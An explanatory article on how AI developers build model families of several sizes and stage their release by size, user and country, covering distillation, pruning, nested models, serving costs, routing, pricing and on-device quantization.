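# Model Tiers and Staged Release of Frontier AI Systems

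## Three ways a release can be limited: by size, by user and by country

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta usually sell model families. A model family is a set of models of different sizes and prices under one name or generation, and a tier is one level of capability, speed and price within it. The top model is usually a frontier model, which means its general capability is at or near the highest reached at the time. The bottom model may be small enough to run on a phone.

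Developers often release a system in steps, with time between them to learn and adjust, a practice called staged release. An early step can leave out the larger models, most users or whole countries. The launch of Google's Gemini 1.0 in December 2023 did all three.

### What a model is and where it runs

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces an answer one token at a time. Most current models also take in images or sound. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. The program chooses each token by putting its input through many multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies and adds with are the model's parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the calculation affects the next, and people in the field use the two terms almost interchangeably.

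A model's parameters are numbers set during training. The model predicts the next token of a text, and a training program compares the prediction with the actual next token and shifts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a file of numbers, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model open-weight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the files of their strongest models and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can decide with each request whether to serve that user in that country. A developer cannot take back a published file, so it can no longer control who runs the model.

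A model's size usually means its number of parameters, and a larger model needs more memory. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 gigabytes, and one with a trillion takes up 2,000. A phone has perhaps 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory for everything it does, so the smaller model might just fit, while the larger one needs a group of specialised chips in a data centre.

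The other cost is arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and a common rule of thumb puts it at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model of 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. With a hundred times the parameters and ten times the text, the figure rises a thousandfold, to 1.2 × 10²⁶. Running the finished model takes roughly 2 × N operations for each token, so a model ten times as large needs about ten times the arithmetic for every word it produces. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token. For those, N counts only the parameters in use.)

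A model can run on a server or on the user's device. A server model processes requests in a data centre, so the user needs a connection and usually an account, and the developer can watch for misuse. An on-device model runs on a phone's or laptop's chip, so it works offline and the user's text can stay on the device. But it has to be small, and the developer sees much less of how people use it.

### The launch of Gemini 1.0

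On 6 December 2023, the heads of Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, announced the Gemini family of models (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023, *Introducing Gemini*). It came in three sizes: Ultra for the most complex tasks, Pro for a wide range of tasks and Nano for use on devices. Google released the three on quite different terms.

Google released Gemini Nano first on the Pixel 8 Pro, its high-end phone. The model summarised recordings in the Recorder app and suggested replies in the phone's keyboard, beginning with a few messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Android developers could sign up for an early preview of the system component that would let their apps use Nano. People with any other phone had to wait, so the hardware requirement limited who could use Nano even though Google did not select users individually.

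Google added Pro to its chatbot, Bard, on the day of the announcement. It worked in English, for text only, in more than 170 countries and territories. Businesses and software developers could build on Pro from 13 December. The list of countries left out Europe. In *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini*, Hsiao (2023), the executive in charge of Bard, promised Europe the new version only "in the near future". 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 1.0 with Nano, Pro, and Ultra sizes* listed the United Kingdom among the places still waiting. Europeans could still use Bard, but with an older model. Pro reached them on 1 February 2024, eight weeks after the first launch. Google's launch posts gave no reason for the delay, and a later section considers whether European law explains such gaps.

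Google did not release Ultra to the public in December, though it published the model's test results. Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects from mathematics to law, compared with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Pichai and Hassabis also reported that it beat the best earlier results on 30 of 32 common benchmarks. Hsiao compared Pro, the model people could try, with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older and weaker model, and Pro won on six of eight benchmarks. Anyone who read Ultra's scores and then opened Bard was therefore using Pro, a weaker model.

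Google said it held Ultra back because it had not finished its trust and safety checks. These included red-teaming, in which trusted outsiders attacked the model to find out how it fails. In the meantime, Google planned to give Ultra to selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts, and to run a trusted-tester programme for the chatbot version. Google released Ultra to the public on 8 February 2024, nine weeks after the announcement, in a paid service named Gemini Advanced. It renamed Bard "Gemini" on the same day.

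Google had more than safety work to do in those nine weeks. In the same passage, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Google was still refining Ultra with further training, including training on people's ratings of its answers. That work makes a model both safer and a better product, and Google also had a paid subscription to prepare. The announcement doesn't show how long the safety checks alone would have delayed Ultra. Nearly every staged release presents the same difficulty, because developers announce the delay and the reason for it together and seldom publish the schedule they would otherwise have kept.

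### The limits defined, and why they are separate

The Gemini launch gives a case of each limit.

- **Release by size** is a staged release in which smaller models come out before larger ones. Nano and Pro came out in December 2023, and Ultra followed in February.
- **Release by access** is a staged release in which selected users get a model before the public does. Google's plan for Ultra took this form. The first stage, open only to users whom the developer chooses, is a limited preview. The last is general availability, when any customer in a supported country can use the model.
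- **A regional launch** is a release that is open in some countries and closed, or delayed, in others. Pro in Bard was one.

Limits by size, by user and by country are separate, and a developer can use any of them without the others. They are easy to mistake for parts of a single policy because Google used all three in one week.

A release can be limited by size alone. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest, and anyone in any country could download each version once it was out.

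Access can be limited by user, regardless of model size. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released two models that differ in who may use them and what they will do. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards (measures that stop or detect misuse) in cybersecurity and biology, and is open to all users. Organisations that do security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This is trusted access, a standing programme that gives vetted users something others do not get. It need not lead to a wider release.

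Google limited access to Gemini 4 Carbon for a few weeks. Newsroom America's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, Genie 4 World Model* (2026) reported that the model went first to the US government and some trusted cyber defenders while Google worked on its safeguards. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026) announced its release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the small, fast model of the same family, two days later. Google thus staged Carbon by access and released the smaller model later, the reverse of what it had done with Ultra.

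A release can also be limited only by country. Pro in Bard was the same model for every user and Google did not vet anyone, but it was available in the United States and not in France. Conversely, a model family can have several tiers and no regional limit of its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Pro in ChatGPT*, a help page from September 2026, has no separate country list for GPT-5.6. The model was available wherever OpenAI already offered its chatbot or developer service, including the European Union and the United Kingdom.

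Charging more for a larger model is not staged release, and neither is offering models in several sizes, though both can look like it. According to the same help page, people on OpenAI's free plan and its cheapest paid plan get only the smallest model, Luna, in the chatbot, while subscribers to more expensive plans get the larger Sol. This limits who uses Sol, but anyone who pays can have it, and OpenAI does not present the free plan as a stage before wider release. *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here* (Gangwar, 2026) recounts that Anthropic released its 5.5 generation from the larger models down, starting with Opus in September 2026, followed by Sonnet and then Haiku. No larger model was held back to pass its tests after a smaller one had been released.

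### The families on sale in December 2026

Most of the names in the table below come from the developers' own pages. The order of Anthropic's tiers follows its *Claude models explained*, and the version numbers of the upper tiers follow its *Models overview*. OpenAI updates its tiers at different times, so the family mixes generations. Astra and Sol reached version 6.2 in November, while Luna's latest is the GPT-6 version released in September, according to *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Terra, the tier between Sol and Luna, appears on OpenAI's September help page only as part of GPT-5.6. Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full in October 2026, in its announcement *Muse Wonder*, and had added the low-cost Muse Ember by 9 November.

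| Developer | Family | Tiers, most capable first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT | GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6.2 Sol; GPT-5.6 Terra; GPT-6 Luna |
| Anthropic | Claude | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (one model); Opus 5.5; Sonnet 5.5; Haiku 5.5 |
| Google | Gemini 4 | Carbon; Neon; Argon; Hydrogen |
| Meta | Muse | Muse Wonder Full; Muse Wonder; Muse Ember |

Google's row is the least certain. Google announced Argon first, on 30 September, and opened it to everyone on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Later that month Google called Carbon its strongest model yet, which puts Argon below it, although *Google models*, Google Cloud's list for business customers, describes the two in identical words. Hydrogen belongs at the bottom because *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) places it beneath both as the everyday model.

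Neon, which followed on 18 November, is harder to place. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* puts it in the middle of the family, between Carbon and Hydrogen. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Neon 61 points on a general index of ability and Carbon 60. The effort setting controls how much work a model does before it answers, and Neon scored 61 only at its highest setting. At the next setting down, it tied with Carbon. Neon was also much faster, at about 110 tokens a second against Carbon's 57. A one-point difference is too small to settle the order, so the table keeps Carbon first because Google reserves it for the longest and hardest tasks.

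The case shows why tiers should not be read as sizes. Developers rarely publish how many parameters their commercial models have, so outsiders infer size from price, speed and the developer's own description, all of which can mislead. The ability of models in a given tier also changes quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) reports a test of office work in which the new Haiku scored 1620, its predecessor from a year earlier scored 735, and the larger Sonnet 5.5 scored 1840. One generation had closed most of the gap between the old small model and the current middle one. Gains of this kind come from better training, and one common method is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. In a staged release, a developer that starts with its smallest tier may therefore be releasing a stronger model than the large one it held back a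 year or two earlier.

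## How and why one developer makes models of several sizes

A developer that already has a large model can use it to make smaller ones better and cheaper to train, so it rarely makes sense to train every model in a family separately, each from random parameters and trillions of tokens of text. The developer can train a small model on the large one's predictions, cut the large model down, or build the small model inside the large one from the start. Smaller models are worth having mainly because they cost less to run, and because no company has enough servers to give everyone its largest model.

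### Distillation, step by step

In distillation, the small model is called the student and the large one the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. They started by observing that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers carry information. Given a picture of a BMW, an image classifier may assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still a far larger one than it assigns "carrot". A student that copies all of the teacher's probabilities therefore learns which mistakes are near misses, which it couldn't learn from the picture's only label, "BMW".

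With language models, the procedure runs like this:

1. The developer feeds the teacher a stretch of text. At each position the teacher gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities are the soft targets. (A hard target is just the token that actually came next.)
2. The student reads the same text and produces its own probabilities.
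3. A loss, a number that grows with the mismatch between the two, measures how far off the student is.
4. The training program shifts the student's parameters slightly to reduce the loss. The teacher's parameters usually stay as they are.

The formula that turns scores into probabilities contains a number T, the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's normal probabilities. A higher T flattens them, so unlikely tokens get a larger share. The developer uses the same T for teacher and student during training, then sets the student's T back to 1 afterwards.

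Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and only three next tokens are possible. The teacher scores Canberra 4, Sydney 2 and Vienna 0. Early in training, the student still confuses Australia with Austria.

| Token | Teacher, T = 1 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 2 | Student, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 86.7% | 60.0% | 66.5% | 47.3% |
| Sydney | 11.7% | 10.0% | 24.5% | 19.3% |
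| Vienna | 1.6% | 30.0% | 9.0% | 33.4% |

Ordinary training uses only the actual next token, Canberra, as its target, so it raises the student's probability for Canberra and lowers it for both other cities. Training on the teacher's probabilities also raises Canberra and sharply lowers Vienna, but it raises Sydney slightly, from 10% towards 11.7%. The student learns that Sydney is a much more plausible mistake than Vienna, which it could not have learned from this line of text alone. At T = 2, the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities for Sydney widens from 1.7 percentage points to 5.2, so the less likely tokens have more influence on training.

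The loss for one token is

L_soft = −T² × Σᵢ pᵢ × ln qᵢ

where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, both at temperature T. In the example it comes to 0.73 at T = 1. It cannot fall below 0.44, the value it reaches when the student matches the teacher exactly. The factor T² is a correction. A higher temperature shrinks the adjustments to the student by roughly 1/T², and the factor restores them. A developer can also mix in the ordinary loss, L_hard = −ln q(correct token), which is 0.51 here:

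L = (1 − λ) × L_hard + λ × L_soft

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with a small weight on the hard part. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found that language models did about as well with no hard part, and that T = 1 produced the best students.

The first test was on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was trained to match the large one's soft targets at T = 20. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network that made 146 errors had none of the large one's protections against memorising its training examples. In a second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's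 training examples. After they corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like only from the probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" when looking at other digits.

The digit network gave nearly all the probability to one answer each time, so at T = 1 its soft targets would have looked much like labels. In text, several words could often plausibly come next, which may be why language models do well without raising T.

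A developer who cannot see a teacher's probabilities can still train a student on the text the teacher writes, which is also called distillation. The teacher can be another company's model. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had identified large-scale attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers, and it gave Claude Fable 5 a classifier to detect such attempts. A student can also pick up its teacher's biases and other traits, which matters for safety testing (discussed in a later section).

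### Pruning and nested models

A developer can start a student model with random parameters, or start with the large model and remove parts of it, which is called pruning. A language model is a stack of layers, each containing many units that work in parallel. Depth pruning removes whole layers, while width pruning removes units within layers. The pruned model is less accurate than the original, so the developer uses distillation to recover accuracy, with the original as the teacher.

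Researchers at Nvidia used this method to make a series of models called Minitron. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes making a whole family by training only the biggest model from scratch, then pruning it in steps to get the others. According to *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), a model of 8 billion parameters cut from one of 15 billion needed 40 times fewer training tokens than Nvidia's previous 8-billion model. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which applies the method to a Polish model, reports that the Minitron researchers shrank models two- to fourfold using less than 3% of the original training data. It also reports that the smaller models scored up to 16% higher on the MMLU exam than models of the same size trained from scratch.

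A pruned model's accuracy also depends on which parts the developer removes. Nvidia's researchers cut Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to about 4 billion parameters in two ways, by narrowing its layers (width pruning) and by removing whole layers (depth pruning). The narrower model was more accurate than the shallower one. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* recommends width pruning for models of up to 15 billion parameters. If the developer removes many layers, the student should learn to match the teacher's intermediate calculations as well as its final probabilities. These models are small by current standards, and the advice may not apply to a frontier model.

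*MatFormer* (2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind and three universities, trains models of several sizes together, without the cutting and the repair. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, a set of units that holds a large share of the layer's parameters. MatFormer puts these units in a fixed order and defines four sizes of block: the first eighth of the units, the first quarter, the first half, and all of them. Each size contains the smaller ones, like a Russian doll. At every training step, the program picks one of the four sizes at random and trains only that one. Every step therefore trains the first eighth of the units, while only about one step in four trains the last half. The units at the front have to learn whatever matters most, because all four models depend on them.

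After training, the developer can extract any of the four models with no further work. The developer can also mix sizes from layer to layer. Four sizes and 20 layers give 4²⁰ combinations, about a trillion, though those that change size gradually between layers work best. Mixing could fill gaps between the sizes in a model family. For example, Meta's Llama 2 came in sizes of 34 and 70 billion parameters, so a customer with hardware for 40 billion had to use the 34-billion model. Training a 40-billion model separately would have taken 4.8 × 10²³ operations, but a nested 70-billion model would already have contained one.

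In the largest language test, a MatFormer model with 850 million parameters yielded smaller models with as few as 582 million, which predicted text better than separately trained models of the same sizes. The method's weakness is its narrow range of sizes. The smallest model still had 68% of the full model's parameters, because only the feed-forward blocks shrank. Nesting therefore suits models of similar sizes, and a family with models for both phones and data centres also needs other methods.

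Google used MatFormer for Gemma 3n, an open-weight model for phones and laptops. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3n* explains that training the larger version, E4B, also optimised a smaller one, E2B, inside it. Developers can assemble sizes between the two, according to Google's *Gemma 3n model overview*. Publishing a nested model's file also publishes all the smaller models inside it, so a developer can stage their release only from smallest to largest.

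### When distilling beats training from scratch

Training a good teacher takes a lot of compute, so distillation can use more compute than it saves. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, measured when this happens. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula that predicts a student's final loss to within about 1%, using the student's size, the number of tokens it trains on, and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size has no separate effect, so two teachers that predict text equally well produce equally good students, even if one is much larger.

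The arithmetic of distillation has three parts:

total operations ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the numbers of parameters in the student and teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each trains on. The first term is the number of operations for the student's training, the second is for the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and the third is for the teacher's own training. (Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact count because the rule of thumb is inaccurate for small models with long inputs.) For a student with 10 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the student's training takes 1.2 × 10²³ operations. The teacher's predictions take 4 × 10²³, more than three times as many as the student's training, and the teacher's training takes 6 × 10²⁴, fifty times as many as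 the student's.

Whether distillation is the better way to train a small model depends on whether the developer has to count the computing power used to train the teacher. If the developer trains a teacher only to produce one student, spending the same total computing power directly on the small model always gives a better result. If the teacher already exists or will have other uses, distillation gives a better result until the student's training budget passes a threshold, which is higher for larger students. Direct training then catches up because, given enough text, it produces the best model possible at its size, while a student is still limited by its imperfect teacher.

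Distillation suits a model family well because the developer wants the large model anyway, as its top tier, and can store its predictions and reuse them to train each smaller model.

However, Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher beyond some point made the student worse, raising its loss, because the student could no longer imitate the teacher well. People in the field call this the capacity gap. It suggests that a family's middle-tier model may be a better teacher for its smallest model than its top model is. The experiments stopped at 12.6 billion parameters and used only English web text, so any estimate of where the gap begins for commercial models is a guess.

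### Llama 4 Behemoth, a teacher that Meta held back

If a developer uses a large model to teach smaller ones, the large model must be trained first, or at least be well into training, even if it is released last. Meta's Llama 4 family is the clearest example. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025 and described a third, Behemoth, which Meta had not yet released. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

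| Model | Parameters used per token | Total parameters | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | Released |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | Released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | Still in training |

Meta credited the quality of the two released models to distillation from Behemoth. For Maverick it used codistillation, in which the student learns while the teacher is still training. Behemoth already had to compute predictions for its own training text, so Meta could use most of them as Maverick's targets with little extra computation. Meta ran Behemoth separately only on text it added for Maverick. The loss combined soft and hard targets, and the weight between them (λ in the formula above) changed during training.

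Meta then reportedly delayed Behemoth's release, first to June and then to the autumn or later, though it had never publicly committed to a date. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that engineers had struggled to improve the model enough. In July, The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed it because it did poorly in internal tests. Testing reportedly stopped once Meta had set up a new AI laboratory, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company had not released everything it developed in the past either. In January 2026, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a technical overview, still listed Behemoth only as previewed.

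The newspapers relied on unnamed sources, so Meta's reasons are not certain, but all the reports point to weak performance rather than danger. To outsiders, the launch looked like a release by size, with the smaller models in April and the largest to follow. Behemoth had already improved Maverick, which the public could use. Anthropic also never released Claude 3.5 Opus, the larger model of its generation, as The Decoder noted in its report on Behemoth.

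A large model can also help make a small one in other ways. Meta's small Muse Ember was the first model the company trained with the help of its larger Muse Wonder. Meta did not specify how Muse Wonder helped, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Meta introduces Muse Ember to power cost-efficient AI agents*. Deutscher guessed that it ran some of the later training, in which a developer refines a finished model on additional data.

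### What a larger model costs to run

Serving a model, which means running it for users, takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, because the program multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. That comes to about 34 billion operations per token for Maverick and 576 billion for Behemoth, 17 times as many.

Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and does 400 trillion useful operations a second, about what Meta got from each chip when it trained Behemoth. Generating a million tokens with Behemoth would take the chip about 24 minutes and cost about 80 cents. Maverick would take about 85 seconds and cost about 5 cents.

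Serving a model in practice costs more than this, especially for output. The program can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it has to write the answer one token at a time and fetch the parameters from memory again for each one, which leaves the chip idle for much of that time. All the parameters also have to be in memory, even if each token uses only a few of them. Scout fits on a single Nvidia H100 chip after quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, while Maverick needs a whole server of them.

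Serving a popular model soon costs more than training it. Training on a token takes about three times the arithmetic of serving one, so the two costs are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens for its users as it trained on. A model trained on 2 trillion tokens reaches that point after serving 6 trillion, which takes two months at 100 billion tokens a day. After that, serving accounts for most of the developer's computing costs, and a smaller model makes every answer cheaper. Developers therefore train small models on far more text than would be efficient if training were the only expense.

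The prices OpenAI charges customers reflect these differences. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists three tiers with prices per million tokens. The last column gives the total price of a job with a million tokens of input, such as a large set of documents, and 200,000 tokens of output.

| Tier | Input | Output | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $5.00 + $6.00 = $11.00 |
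| Terra | $2.50 | $15.00 | $2.50 + $3.00 = $5.50 |
| Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | $1.00 + $1.20 = $2.20 |

Output costs six times as much as input on every tier, and Sol costs exactly five times as much as Luna. These round ratios look like a pricing decision, so they are weak evidence of the models' sizes.

Prices for the cheapest models also change quickly. By November the newer GPT-6 Luna cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, the same as Muse Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5. At those prices, the job in the table would have cost 20 cents.

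### Sending each job to the right tier

A customer who uses several tiers can save most of the cost of the top one. If 80% of the jobs above go to Luna and 20% to Sol, the average cost is

0.8 × $2.20 + 0.2 × $11.00 = $3.96

which is 64% less than using Sol for everything. Sol still accounts for more than half of the bill.

Getting this saving requires sorting the jobs, which a router can do automatically. A router is a program, often a small model itself, that reads each request and picks a tier. It can also send everything to the cheap tier first and pass on only the failures. In the example, running Luna on every job and Sol on a fifth of them as well would cost $4.40 on average.

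A router that decides in advance can misjudge a request because it has only the request to go on, and a short question such as "Is this clause enforceable?" can be very hard. Trying the small model first works only with a reliable check on its answers. Programmers can run tests on software, but there is no such test for a summary that leaves out the main point, and a small model's mistakes can read as smoothly as its correct answers.

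The two kinds of routing error also differ in cost. Sending an easy job to Sol wastes $8.80, while sending a hard one to Luna risks a wrong answer. If a wrong answer wastes an hour of someone's time, worth $60, Luna is the better choice only when there is less than a 15% chance that it fails where Sol would have succeeded ($8.80 / $60). That threshold is much lower for a contract or a medical question, and a router that receives only the text cannot determine what is at stake.

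In September 2026, OpenAI left much of this choice to ChatGPT's paying users. Plus and Pro subscribers used a slider to set how much Sol thought before it answered. OpenAI explained that the fastest setting did not increase automatically for complex requests or when users asked the chatbot to "think harder". Business customers had a setting for automatic extra thinking. ChatGPT could still switch models automatically for safety reasons or when a user had run out of allowance. For example, a subscriber on the $200 plan who had used up the week's 200 messages to GPT-6 Pro continued with the older GPT-5.6 at a medium setting. Users who don't notice such a switch may judge the top model by another model's answers.

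In agent systems, a large model often decides which tasks go to a smaller one. Deutscher describes the usual arrangement, in which the frontier model splits a request into smaller tasks and hands them to agents that run on a cheaper model. Meta built Muse Ember to be the cheaper model. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) lists its intended uses, including calls to other software, parts of coding jobs, extracting data and reading long documents. An agent repeats these steps so often that a low price per step matters more than exceptional ability. The large model receives the whole job before it delegates anything, which should help it judge difficulty, but the customer pays frontier prices for the planning.

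### Scarce servers and separate schedules

Price is one way to ration a large model, and a company that runs short of servers may need others. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected demand to be very high and hard to predict. The model cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so the job in the table would have come to $20. Developers and large companies that paid by use got full access at once. For people and teams on subscriptions, Anthropic announced a different plan:

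- Until 22 June, the Pro, Max and Team plans, and company plans with a fee per user, included Fable 5 at no extra cost.
- From 23 June, Anthropic would take it out of those plans, and subscribers would have to buy usage credits.
- Anthropic would make it a standard part of subscriptions again once it had enough capacity. If there was room, it would extend the first period.

The difference between the groups makes commercial sense. Customers who pay by the token bring in more money with every request, while subscribers pay a flat fee, so their heavy use of the most expensive model takes up servers without adding revenue. Anthropic had put safeguards on Fable 5 for general use, and this schedule dealt only with capacity. It was still a staged release, with set dates and different levels of access for different groups, and someone who looked only at who had access could easily have mistaken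 it for a safety precaution.

OpenAI rations its strongest models mainly through message allowances. In September the $100 plan included 50 messages a week to GPT-6 Pro, and the standard business plan included 15 a month. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, it also planned to limit a faster version of Sol to selected customers while it added capacity. That version was to run from July on special hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras, at up to 750 tokens a second.

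A family of several tiers also lets a developer sell to people with very different budgets. With only Sol, OpenAI would have had to charge free users or cover the cost of their use itself. It can afford to give Luna away, and it put no fixed limit on everyday text chats with that model. A bank or a drug company, meanwhile, may be willing to pay five times as much for a slightly better answer. A developer that makes only one size of model loses one of these groups to competitors.

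A developer can update its tiers on separate schedules. OpenAI named its capability tiers Sol, Terra and Luna, and says they "can advance on their own cadence". The company can release a better small model as soon as it is ready, and a delay to the largest model doesn't hold up the others. Separate schedules also make staged releases harder to recognise, because a large model that comes out two months after a small one may simply have been finished later.

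### How close the cheap tiers come to the top ones

Whether a cheap tier can stand in for an expensive one depends heavily on the task. The gaps in programming between GPT-5.6 tiers were small. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM 5.2 in coding* reports coding index scores of 77.4 for Sol, 76.7 for Terra and 71.4 for Luna, so a customer who chose Terra over Sol gave up less than a point for half the price. The spread was wider on the general Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, where Luna scored 51 in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and Sol scored 59 in August (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.2*, 2026).

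The cost of a task depends on the model's effort setting as well as its tier. In September, Sol scored 61 at its highest effort setting and cost $0.95 per task. One setting lower, it scored 59 and cost $0.63, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's fast and cheap line, also scored 59 and cost $0.58.

Meta's family shows a much larger difference in cost. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) compared the small Muse Ember with Muse Wonder on a newer version of the index, whose scores do not compare with the summer's. Ember scored 36 at $0.14 per task, and Wonder 44 at $6.95. A customer who chose Ember gave up 8 points and paid a fiftieth of the price. On AutomationBench-AA, a test of routine business tasks in programs such as Gmail, the two were level at 68.1%, as was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. (Meta itself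 gives Ember only 37.8 on a test of that name, so the two companies probably scored it differently.)

A month later the gap had nearly closed. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 8 December, put the updated model 3 points behind Wonder at about a ninetieth of the cost. As a coding agent, it scored 46 points to Wonder's 44.

The ratios of fifty and ninety reflect Wonder's price as much as Ember's quality. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, set to low effort, also scored 41 and cost $0.18 per task, a small fraction of what Wonder cost. Wonder is also behind the frontier, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon reached 61 on the index in November. A small model can therefore nearly match the larger one in its family and still be far behind the best model on sale.

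Ember's greatest weakness is factual knowledge. It answered 21.1% of questions correctly on a test of facts, the lowest share among models of similar general ability, compared with 34.7% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 50.5% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It declined to answer 64% of the questions, which kept its rate of invented answers at half of Haiku's. Version 1.1 tried more questions and got 25.0% right, but it also invented more answers. Storing facts takes parameters, and a small model has fewer to spare. This matters little when the model is used as an agent that can look things up, but a person who asks it directly will often get no answer.

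## Models that run on phones and laptops

A model that runs on a phone or laptop has to fit in the device's memory, and the chip has to read it from memory fast enough to generate text at a useful speed. Running it also heats the device and drains the battery.

### Fitting a model into memory

A model with N parameters of b bits each takes up

memory in bytes = N × b / 8

The larger of the two Nano models that Google released in 2023 had 3.25 billion parameters, according to *Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take up 6.5 GB of memory, and the phone's operating system and other apps need memory too. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), a study of energy use on Android phones, notes that a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits needs over 14 GB, more than most top-end phones can give an app. Google stored Nano's parameters at 4 bits, according to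 *On-Device Language Models* (2024), a review of the field. At that precision, the larger model takes up 1.6 GB.

Quantization achieves this saving by rounding the parameters. Four bits can represent only 16 values, and two bits only four, so the program splits the parameters into small groups and stores a step size for each group. It then stores each parameter as a small code, which is the number of steps from zero. If the largest parameter in a group is 0.42, the 4-bit codes could be the whole numbers from −8 to 7, with a step of 0.06. The 2-bit codes could be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, with a step of 0.28.

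| Original parameter | After rounding to 4 bits | After rounding to 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.14 |

The step sizes also take up space. If each group of 64 parameters has a 16-bit step and a 16-bit offset, these add half a bit per parameter, which would bring Nano to about 1.8 GB.

A developer can round the parameters after training, which takes minutes for a small model but makes it less accurate. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the rounding during training, so the model learns to compensate for it. Apple (2025) used this method to store its on-device model of about 3 billion parameters at 2 bits each, which cuts the memory from about 6 GB to about 0.75 GB. The model's score fell from 67.8 to 64.4 on the MMLU exam and from 85.1 to 82.3 on a test of following instructions.

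### Speed, heat and battery

To write one token, the chip has to read every parameter it uses from memory. The speed of reading, called memory bandwidth, therefore sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth / gigabytes read per token

The table applies this to a phone that reads 50 GB a second, for the larger Nano and for a model with a hundred times as many parameters.

| | 3.25 billion parameters | 325 billion parameters |
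|---|---|---|
| Memory at 4 bits | 1.6 GB | 163 GB |
| Highest speed | 31 tokens a second | 0.3 tokens a second |
| Time for an answer of 200 tokens | 6.5 seconds | 11 minutes |

The larger model wouldn't fit in the phone's memory. A data centre can spread the model over several chips and serve many customers with each read of its parameters, while a phone reads them for one person.

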